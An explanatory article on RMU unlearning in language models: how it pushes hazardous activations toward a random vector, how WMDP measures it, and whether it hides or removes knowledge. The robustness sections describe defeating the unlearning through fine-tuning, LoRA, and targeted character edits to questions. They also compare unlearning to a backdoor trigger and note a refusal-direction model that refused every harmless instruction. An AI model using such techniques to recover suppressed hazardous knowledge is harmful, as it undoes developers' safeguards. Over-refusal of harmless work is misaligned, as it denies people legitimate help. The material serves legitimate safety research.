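# Random-vector activation scrambling (RMU) in language model unlearning, and how well it lasts

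## What unlearning is meant to do and how it is measured

Machine unlearning techniques aim to remove something a trained AI model has learned, such as one person's records, the text of a book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is one such technique for large language models. It trains a model further so that the numbers the model computes internally on hazardous text move toward a fixed random vector, while those for other text stay roughly the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with a test of hazardous knowledge. Researchers still compare newer methods with RMU. For example, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) examines it alongside eleven others. The main dispute about RMU is whether it destroys knowledge or only blocks access to it.

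Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but retraining a large model for every request is impractical. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that researchers therefore looked for more efficient ways to match the result of retraining from scratch without that data, which the field often calls the "gold standard".

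That standard fits hazardous knowledge badly. A developer worried about bioweapons wants to remove a whole area of competence, which no list of documents fully defines. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting documents before training cannot target a general pattern that the model learns from many texts, each perhaps harmless on its own. Ataee and Triantafillou use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular training data and "unlearning" for removing a concept or capability. They place hazardous knowledge mainly under unlearning.

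### Refusing, hiding and removing

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal) can bring it out. Li and colleagues argued that unlearning is safer because even a successful jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. A developer could also filter hazardous text out of the training data and train a new model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, called this impractical given the size of the datasets. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) have since done it in *Deep Ignorance*, with models of 6.9 billion parameters, but filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

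According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), successful unlearning should keep the unwanted behaviour from returning when people try to extract the knowledge, when the model faces unfamiliar situations such as another language, and after small amounts of further training. A method that only makes knowledge hard to reach may withstand extraction attempts but fail after further training.

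Deeb and Roger give the difference between hiding and removing an exact form. Take a fact that nobody could guess from general knowledge, for instance whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model (the numbers that training sets), and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

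where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words: had the true answer been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. If they would be, the answer is still in there somewhere, whatever the model outputs when someone asks.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so researchers test for remaining knowledge by trying to recover it. If accuracy returns after an intervention that could not have supplied the answers, the answers were still in the weights. Accuracy that stays low doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because another intervention might have recovered it.

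Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal in this sense, because knowledge that no attacker could reach would do no harm. Removal may also not be enough for safety, since *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models can reconstruct a capability even after unlearning has succeeded.

### The parts of a model that unlearning touches

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

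Both blocks add their output to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. After each layer, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for each possible next token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. RMU relies on this persistence, which means a disturbance introduced early can reach every later layer.

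An activation is the vector that a model computes for a token at a given layer. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again. RMU changes the weights so that the model produces the intended activations.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a much smaller body of text. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. The matrices B and A are long and thin, and their product has low rank, so it can change the layer's output in only a few independent directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 together, or 0.4% as many. A set of these small matrices is called a LoRA adapter. On GPT-3,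 which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

Unlearning methods such as RMU are a kind of fine-tuning that usually uses two sets of text, as Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. The forget set holds text from the domain the developer wants removed, and the retain set holds text on which the model should stay unchanged. For biology, Li and colleagues filled the forget set with the research papers behind their test questions. They left out the questions themselves because they wanted a method that generalises from a limited sample to a whole domain.

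### WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a test with 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The writers first set out the stages an attacker would have to go through, then asked what the attacker would need to know at each stage. Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement, because they doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the damage to a model's general abilities.

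The questions are proxies, because a public list of dangerous facts would help attackers. Each question covers a precursor to hazardous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of it. The assumption is that a model that loses the proxy knowledge also loses the dangerous knowledge nearby. Li and colleagues ran a limited test of this using 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one method.

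Every question has four options, so guessing gets 25% right on average. The evaluator usually compares the scores the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as its choice. The model does not write an answer with this method, so it cannot lower its result by refusing.

A model badly damaged by unlearning would also score 25%, so papers also report MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including law, history and philosophy. A good method lowers the WMDP score to about 25% and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. The MMLU average can hide a steep loss in one subject close to the forget set, such as virology, so O'Brien and colleagues reported the 53 subjects outside biology separately from high-school and college biology.

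### What accuracy leaves out

Li and colleagues wrote that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Many later studies address whether a low score is good evidence that a model lacks this knowledge.

Part of the problem is that some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. Three language models that saw only the answer options still picked the right one in 405 of the 1,273 cases. A model can therefore score well above 25% with no knowledge of the subject, and a difference of a few points between two unlearned models may reflect only such shortcuts. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues also used a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

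The forget set also matches the questions less closely than the design assumes. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of those matches were coincidental. A substantial fraction of WMDP questions therefore depends on knowledge from outside the forget set, and a method that perfectly erased the influence of the forget texts might still leave accuracy above chance.

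A score near 25% on four-option questions can mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it is strongly inclined not to answer. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model picked it 12.4% of the time and the RMU model 62.5%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that evaluators should also grade open-ended answers, because quite different behaviours can produce the same multiple-choice result. A high score shows that a model has certain facts, but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model might still be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

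For the dispute over RMU the most serious gap is that accuracy describes output. It cannot tell an empty store from a locked one. To learn which it is, researchers intervene on the unlearned model, by training it or by altering its activations, and then run the test again. A convenient summary of the result is the recovery fraction, the share of the lost accuracy that the intervention brings back:

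recovery fraction = (accuracy after the intervention − unlearned accuracy) / (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 64% on WMDP before unlearning, 30% after it, and 47% after a later intervention. Unlearning lowered the score by 34 points and the intervention regained 17, so the recovery fraction is 17/34, or one half. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The value can exceed 1 if the model scores higher after the intervention than it did before unlearning. It is unreliable when unlearning lowered the score by only a few points, because a small error in any of the three scores then changes it a lot.

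Deeb and Roger report a different number, the recovery rate, which is not comparable with the recovery fraction. It is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the invented case still scored 64% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 47/64, or 73%, while the recovery fraction is 50%. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge and was guessing would still have a recovery rate of 25/64, or 39%.

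### Behind an API or in anyone's hands

How much unlearning matters depends on who holds the model's weights. Many companies offer a model through an API, an interface that lets customers send text and receive text back. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can watch for abuse, filter what goes in and out, and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a company can open a closed model later but cannot call back an open one. It also cannot see what people do with the copies. External safeguards such as content filters offer little help because users can trivially disable them, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. It also places advanced open-weight models only several months behind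 the best closed ones.

Li and colleagues designed RMU for models served over an API, where an attacker sees the model's outputs but has no access to its activations or weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model over the API, which could bring hazardous knowledge back, but the company can apply unlearning again before deploying the customer's version. Li and colleagues therefore did not require RMU to withstand fine-tuning after unlearning. They saw some use for RMU in open-weight models too, since it would keep people from misusing a model exactly as downloaded, but they acknowledged that fine-tuning could restore what RMU had suppressed, as their own test showed.

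Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot stop people who download them from fine-tuning the model. They can try as often as they like, using a LoRA adapter if they have little money. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models still take substantial computing power and skill to fine-tune, which limits this to well-resourced actors. But any one of them can publish the altered model for everyone else. A developer can therefore conclude little from a WMDP score of 25% at release until someone has measured how much training it takes to raise the score again.

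## How RMU pushes hazardous activations toward a random vector

RMU is a short fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs, but RMU computes its loss only from the activations at one layer partway through the model. On hazardous text, training moves those activations toward a random vector, so later layers receive scrambled input and the model answers badly.

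### The two losses

Fine-tuning needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the goal. Each update changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Li and colleagues gave RMU a loss with two parts, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. They start with two copies of the same model, train one, and keep the other frozen as a reference.

Before training, the developer draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each of the 4,096 entries in a Zephyr-7B activation. Dividing these numbers by the length of the vector they form gives a vector u of length 1. Multiplying u by a constant c gives the target vector c·u, which has length c and the same direction as u. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the developer draws u only once and keeps it for the whole run.

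Now take one token of hazardous text, and let h be its activation at the chosen layer in the copy under training. The forget loss is the squared distance between h and the target:

forget loss = ‖h − c·u‖²

For a token from the retain set, let h₀ be its activation in the frozen copy. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two copies:

retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖²

Training averages each loss over many tokens and minimises their weighted sum:

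total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The constant α sets how heavily a disturbance to ordinary text counts against progress on hazardous text.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the random draw gives (0.3, 0.4). Dividing by its length, 0.5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8), and with c = 6.5 the target is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token's activation starts at (1, −1), so its forget loss is (1 − 3.9)² + (−1 − 5.2)² = 8.41 + 38.44 = 46.85. An ordinary token's activation starts at (2, 1) in both copies, so its retain loss is 0 and the total loss is 46.85.

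After some updates, the hazardous token's activation has reached (3.5, 5.0), and its forget loss is down to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. But the ordinary token's activation has drifted to (2.1, 0.9). Its retain loss is only 0.02, but multiplying by α = 1200 gives 24, so the total is 24.2. This small drift now accounts for nearly all of the loss. If further updates bring the ordinary activation back to (2.01, 0.99) and leave the hazardous one unchanged, the total drops to 0.44. By then the hazardous activation has grown from a length of 1.4 to 6.1, while the ordinary one is almost exactly as long as before.

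In a real model nobody can move activations one at a time like this, because the same weights process both kinds of text. Training can lower both losses only by finding weights that shift activations a lot when the text shows signs of hazardous content and almost not at all otherwise. The fixed vector alone can't supply this selectivity. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added vectors of a related kind to the activations of running models without training them. As they increased the strength, the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed where they were or fell together.

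Li and colleagues tracked the length of activations in Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, during unlearning. The length rose sharply on hazardous text after around 200 updates, but it stayed close to its original value on harmless biology and programming text, even though none of that harmless text was in the retain set.

### Which weights change, and on which texts

Li and colleagues compute both losses at a single layer, ℓ, and update only the MLP blocks in that layer and the two before it, reasoning that these blocks encode the model's knowledge. This restriction saves a lot of memory, which let them apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model.

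Updating only three layers also limits what RMU can erase. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and the MLP blocks of three of them hold about 7% of its weights. RMU leaves all the other weights unchanged, including those in every layer after ℓ. Some hazardous facts may have depended on the three altered layers. But any fact stored in a later layer is still there, and the model fails to use it only because the activations that reach that layer have changed.

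For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues chose ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. They found the layer by trying every one from the third to the last, and they tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates. They used ℓ = 7, c = 300 and α = 1600 for the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and ℓ = 15, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B. The values of c aren't comparable across models because activations naturally differ in size between models and between layers.

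The whole procedure takes little compute. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) repeated it on Zephyr-7B in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They used 500 updates on batches of four passages, or about 2,000 hazardous passages of at most 768 tokens each. Their model scored 28.8% on the biology part of WMDP, compared with 31.2% for Li and colleagues' model, so the result does not depend on one lab's run.

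To remove knowledge of two domains at once, Li and colleagues alternate between one update on biology and one on cybersecurity. They built the cybersecurity forget set by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages on offensive hacking. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored at least 9.

The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also collected retain sets for ordinary biology and computing, the knowledge that unlearning is most likely to damage, but they found that RMU worked better when the retain set's content was clearly different from the forget set's. Similar content led the model to relearn what it was supposed to lose. A paper on harmless microbiology shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on dangerous pathogens, so the two losses would push similar activations in opposite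 directions. Wikitext mostly avoids this conflict, but it provides little information about where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins.

### How random the random vector is

Every entry of RMU's random vector u is zero or positive, so u can point in only some directions.

The cosine between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree: 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle. Take two independent draws x and y with d entries each, before any normalisation (which changes length but not direction). A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so the product of two independent ones averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the dot product of x and y is close to d/4. The square of such a number averages 1/3, so each vector has a squared length close to d/3. Therefore

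cosine ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4

Two RMU vectors drawn with different random seeds are only about 41 degrees apart, while two vectors drawn evenly from all directions would almost always be within a few degrees of a right angle. For RMU vectors with 4,096 entries, the cosine between pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so about 95% of pairs have a cosine between 0.74 and 0.76.

The draws overlap because they all share a large component along the direction in which every entry is equal. The cosine between u and that direction is (1/2)/√(1/3), or about 0.87, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. With c = 6.5, the target vector has a component of length 5.6 along the shared direction and a component of length 3.25 that changes from draw to draw. Anyone who knows how RMU makes u can therefore guess its direction to within about 30 degrees without seeing the model. A researcher who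 repeats RMU with five seeds to show that the choice of direction doesn't matter has tested only five fairly similar directions.

The difference also matters for a claim about whether u could match a concept by accident. Many researchers think that models represent concepts such as truthfulness or refusal as directions in activation space, and a target along one of these directions could have strange effects. In 2026 Dang and colleagues proved that this alignment is very unlikely for a vector drawn uniformly from all directions. Its cosine similarity with any given concept direction stays within ±ε with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is about 98.8%.

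The proof assumes vectors drawn evenly from all directions, so it does not cover RMU's u, whose entries are all non-negative. The cosine between u and a concept direction depends on how closely the concept direction aligns with the shared direction. If the concept direction's positive and negative entries roughly cancel, u is still nearly orthogonal to it. Otherwise, the overlap can be substantial. This is probably a small problem in practice, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the concept directions that the proof doesn't need.

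It can be essential to draw u only once instead of redrawing it at every step. Dang and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a variant of RMU whose target is the token's original activation plus c times a unit vector, h₀ + c·u. With one fixed random vector, Zephyr-7B's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new random vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, and the hazardous activations kept nearly the same direction as in the untouched model, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. With the fixed vector, the similarity was 0.11.

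If the new vectors point evenly in all directions, they average to zero, and the expected forget loss is ‖h − h₀‖² + c². This is smallest when h = h₀, so leaving the model unchanged minimizes the loss. RMU's own vectors are non-negative, so they don't average to zero. With c = 6.5, their mean has length 5.6, so even drawing a new vector at every step should push the activations steadily in the vectors' shared direction.

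### From a "novice" direction to a random one

RMU replaced Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a more elaborate method with a more appealing rationale. The first release of the WMDP paper, in March 2024, presented CUT. It had the same retain loss as RMU, but its forget loss used a direction that was intended to be meaningful instead of a random one.

Li and colleagues made a list of hazardous topics. For each topic they gave the frozen model two short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice in the topic and one telling it that it was an expert. They subtracted the second activation from the first:

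v = activation(novice prompt) − activation(expert prompt)

At each step, CUT picked one of these vectors and set the target for a hazardous token at h₀ + c·v, its original activation shifted from "expert" toward "novice". Li and colleagues hoped this would give the model a novice's grasp of dangerous subjects. They argued at the time that such a vector was more precise than a generic direction, and that a badly chosen direction might damage the model in unintended ways.

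Li and colleagues then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a method to see whether it matters, and found that the "novice" direction didn't. They concluded that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, regardless of direction. So they dropped the prompts, substituted a random vector of the same length, and called the simpler method RMU. The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 presents only RMU. It also lists 3,668 questions in WMDP, down from 4,157 in the first release, and both numbers are still in use.

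The paper gives no figures for this conclusion, but its successive versions allow a rough check. RMU's random vector did about as well as CUT's vector, which was designed to represent ignorance. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy to 29.3% on biology and 24.9% on cybersecurity, with an MMLU score of 57.0%. The corresponding scores for RMU were 31.2%, 28.2% and 57.1%. On Yi-34B, the two methods scored within a quarter of a point of each other on both parts of WMDP, and RMU did less damage to MMLU (70.6% against 69.0%). The questions changed between versions, so differences of a few points mean little.

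Experiments by Dang and colleagues (2026) also support this, using target directions that do have a meaning. They found concept directions by training a simple classifier to tell two sets of prompts apart by their activations, then used these directions in the variant described above. A truthfulness direction lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score from 54.4% to 28.2%, and a random one lowered it to 25.6%. On Llama-3-8B, a refusal direction lowered the score from 58.7% to 31.8%, and a random one lowered it to 34.0%.

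The choice of direction has little effect on how far the WMDP score falls, but a large effect on what else the model does. The Llama model trained toward the refusal direction refused every one of a set of harmless instructions, while the original model refused 3.8% of them. A Zephyr model trained toward a direction for naming capital cities improved at that task from 24.6% to 69.0% when the prompt did not explain what to do.

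This history matters for the dispute over whether RMU destroys knowledge. In the announcement of the first release, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether", and the paper supported the claim with linear probes, simple classifiers that recovered little from the unlearned activations. The claim fits the idea of turning the model into a novice much better than it fits the use of a long random vector, which represents no state of knowledge and would plausibly lower the score by drowning out whatever the activation held before.

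In theory, RMU's target has one advantage over CUT's. CUT's target is the original activation plus an offset, so a model that matched it exactly would keep all the information the original held about the token at that point. RMU's target contains nothing of the original activation. If the forget loss reached zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation, c·u, and later layers could not distinguish one hazardous sentence from another.

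Real training does not get that far. In their 2024 analysis, Dang and colleagues treat a hazardous activation as c·u plus a small error that varies with the input. Any surviving information about the text would have to be in that error. Results from the 2026 variant also suggest that RMU could get its low scores without this advantage. The variant's target keeps the original activation in full, as CUT's did, and the WMDP score still falls to about 26%. Dang and colleagues accept that their variant may only mask the knowledge, so a low score alone can't show that RMU does more than that.

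### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table gives their scores before and after unlearning. Scores are percentages of correct answers except in the last row, MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the quality of a model's conversation.

| | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
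| WMDP chemistry (not unlearned) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
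| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU removed 84% of the margin above guessing on the biology questions, 83% on cybersecurity, and 3% on MMLU. Chemistry is a useful control because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it. The chemistry score barely changed, so RMU evidently doesn't just make a model bad at questions about dangerous things.

The three older methods in the comparison did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from the original model's outputs on the forget set and match them elsewhere, left the biology score at 43.8% and cut MMLU to 51.2%. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, left biology at 50.2% and cut MMLU to 40.7%. LLMU hardly lowered the biology score (59.5%) but still lowered MMLU by 13 points. The comparison was somewhat uneven because SCRUB and SSD came from image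 classification, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They also noted that SCRUB performs poorly without most of the relevant training data, which is the normal situation for hazardous knowledge.

A capable model that knew no virology could still use cues such as answer length, which alone was enough to score 46% when O'Brien and colleagues tried it. The RMU models score only 31% to 34% on the biology questions, so they don't seem to use even these cues. This hints that RMU does something other than make a model ignorant, and it is what we would expect if the hazardous wording of a question disrupts the model's processing as a whole.

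RMU's main side effect is lost knowledge in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to chance level or below on MMLU's introductory virology questions, and all three models lost between 20 and 38 points on computer security. The models mostly kept their performance in college biology and college computer science. A fall of 26 points in virology lowers the MMLU average by less than half a point, so the average barely reflects losses that a nurse or a network administrator would notice. Li and colleagues attributed the imprecision to Wikitext, which does not specify exactly what the model should keep. They released their unused biology and computing retain sets in the hope that later methods could use them better.

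RMU can also damage related knowledge when the target subject has nothing to do with weapons. Li and colleagues used it to unlearn economics, physics and law in Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the forget set, and each time tested a closely related subject that the model was supposed to keep. Unlearning economics lowered the economics score from 60.2% to 27.3% and the econometrics score by only four points. Unlearning physics lowered physics from 38.8% to 27.0% and mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%. Unlearning law damaged the related subject much more. International and professional law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

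## What the trained model does with a hazardous input

RMU changes the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. When someone then asks the model about a dangerous pathogen, these blocks respond to signs of hazardous content by adding a large vector to the residual stream. The later layers cannot use the result, so the model gives a wrong answer or writes nonsense. In an example from Łucki and colleagues, the model was given a multiple-choice biology question and, instead of answering, listed more options, most of which were just the word "Were".

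### Detecting the topic

RMU models are very sensitive to keywords. Łucki and colleagues compare their response to a step function, which jumps between values at a threshold. Once a hazardous concept triggers the response, the distortion affects every later token in the prompt.

The training would explain why the distortion persists. The forget loss covers every token of a hazardous passage, including words such as "the", while the retain loss penalises any shift in the same words in Wikipedia articles. The edited layers therefore have to distinguish the two cases by context, which the attention blocks carry over from earlier words. In a model like Zephyr, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so words before the first suspicious term keep roughly their normal activations, while the activations of all the words after it can be distorted.

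A harmless question can set off the same response. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question they used with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the forget set. In an anatomy question about facial nerve paralysis, for example, the virus's name replaced one of the wrong descriptions of the paralysis. This should make the questions slightly easier, because the new option is plainly wrong. The original Zephyr-7B's accuracy did rise, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the RMU version's fell from 56.8% to 47.3%.

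Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did much worse than Zephyr. With RMU, Llama fell from 60.3% to 34.4%, and Mistral fell from 58.2% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If the response is a step function, and a model guesses whenever the name triggers it, these scores imply that one name disrupted about 30% of the questions for Zephyr, 73% for Llama and 93% for Mistral. The name always comes early enough to interfere, because the model chooses its answer at the end of the prompt, after reading all four options.

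Longer phrases from the forget set lowered accuracy more. Dang and colleagues picked phrases that closely matched the overall content of their source documents. Inserting two-token phrases into the questions lowered the Zephyr model's accuracy from 57.0% to 52.7%, and inserting 16-token phrases lowered it to 41.8%. Among two-token phrases, those that matched their documents well lowered accuracy more than those that matched poorly. The edited layers therefore seem to respond to how strongly a phrase suggests the topic, as well as to particular words.

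This fragility is a practical problem for a developer who serves the model over an API, since customers with no interest in weapons will mention viruses and malware. Other unlearning methods are fragile too. Dang and colleagues tested six methods that train the model's outputs directly, and all six scored lower than RMU on the altered questions, between 24.9% and 43.2%.

The detector also misses hazardous questions. Łucki and colleagues made small character-level changes to the WMDP biology questions that left their wording and meaning intact. Changes made without regard to how the model responded had no significant effect. Targeted changes, at one setting of the procedure, narrowed the gap between the RMU model's score and the original model's from 34.5 points to 2.2. The RMU model now correctly answered the question that had produced the string of "Were"s, then continued with coherent text.

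This comparison used the altered questions for both models. The changes may have made the questions harder for the original model too, so the 2.2-point gap does not mean that the RMU model fully recovered its old score of 64%. But stray characters contain no biology, so the knowledge behind the answers it regained must still have been in its weights.

### The comparison with a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning does much the same thing by accident. In their analogy, the forget set corresponds to the tampered data, its vocabulary is the trigger, and the target vector c·u is the behaviour it sets off. The retain loss acts as a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on everything else. Unlike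 an attacker, the developer does not design the trigger, and the model gains no malicious ability.

From this they conclude that current methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. The test with the virus's name can't establish that alone, since a model that had lost its knowledge of virology could still be disrupted by the name. But the test shows that the disturbance can block knowledge the model has. The RMU model answers many anatomy questions correctly, then gets some of them wrong when a virus's name is added to the options. The same disturbance could cause a wrong answer to a hazardous question, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model no longer knows the right one.

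Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called random noise augmentation. It adds fresh random noise δ to the retain target at every step, so the retain loss for a token becomes

retain loss = ‖h − (h₀ + δ)‖²

where each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ν. The purpose is to make a model less sensitive to forget-set terms in harmless questions. They state plainly that it does not erase knowledge.

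Their theory treats such a term as a small random disturbance to the activations, with variance η in each entry. To a first approximation, the model's output then shifts by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. They estimate the probability p that a model trained with noise rejects the disturbance, meaning that its loss does not rise where the ordinary unlearned model's loss does:

p ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

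Here r measures how much more sensitive the loss is to the activations when the term is present. With η = ν and r = 1, p is about 35%. More noise raises p, but never above one half, so the guarantee is weak.

The theory's assumption that the disturbances average to zero is also questionable for RMU. If a forget-set term acts as a trigger for c·u, the disturbance should lean toward u. Dang and colleagues support the assumption by plotting the disturbances along their two main directions of variation and finding them centred near zero. But the standard way to find such directions subtracts the average first, which would centre the plot whatever the original average was.

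The theory also assumes that the noise ends up in the trained model's own activations, although training adds it only to the target. The noise averages out, as it does when a forget target's random vector changes at every step, so the best possible h is still h₀. Any benefit for RMU must therefore come from the randomness that the noise adds to individual updates.

The noise still has a benefit. The table shows RMU's accuracy with and without it. The WMDP scores are averages of the biology and cybersecurity parts.

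| | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, RMU | 56.8 | 60.3 | 58.2 |
| MMLU with the virus's name, RMU | 47.3 | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| MMLU with the virus's name, RMU and noise | 52.3 | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| WMDP, RMU | 28.2 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| WMDP, RMU and noise | 29.8 | 34.6 | 31.7 |

The noise also improved accuracy on real questions from college biology, a neighbouring subject. It raised the score of the RMU-trained Llama-3-8B from 34.7% to 60.4% and that of Mistral-7B from 25.0% to 38.1%. Without the noise, both had scored far worse than the models Li and colleagues trained.

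On Zephyr, though, weight decay, a standard setting that keeps weights small, achieved about half the improvement (49.7%). The noise didn't help RMU against the longer phrases, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points at every phrase length. Noise-augmented models also generally recover more of the hazardous knowledge when someone fine-tunes them, even on harmless text.

### Outweighing the original activation

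Detecting the topic helps only if the edited layers then change the activation enough to affect the model's output. In a 2024 analysis, Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, with c fixed at 6.5. It worked only at layers 3 to 10.

The length of the activations explains this. In the early layers, activations on hazardous text start out shorter than 6.5. During training they grow rapidly toward that length, and the forget loss falls. From layer 11 on, they start out longer than 6.5 and stay about the same length throughout training, and the forget loss never gets close to zero.

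A simplified calculation suggests why the starting length matters so much. Suppose a hazardous token's original activation h₀ has length L and lies at a right angle to u, and the edited layers simply add c·u to it. The new activation has length √(L² + c²), and its cosine with u is c/√(L² + c²). With c = 6.5, two cases look very different:

- If L = 2, the length grows to 6.8 and the cosine with u is 0.96, so the activation now points almost entirely along the random vector.
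- If L = 20, the length grows only to 21 and the cosine is 0.31. Most of the activation is still what it was before.

In the second case, the forget loss falls from 442 to 400 and stays there. To lower it further, the edited layers would have to cancel the original activation, which differs from token to token. Adding one common vector is far easier for three MLP blocks to learn than subtracting thousands of different ones.

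Later layers also tolerate disturbances better. Dang and colleagues added a noise vector ξ to an activation h and measured how much the output g of the following layers changed, relative to its original size:

noise sensitivity = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

In models without unlearning, this number was lower in deeper layers, so a disturbance has to be larger in a deep layer than in an early one to scramble the output equally.

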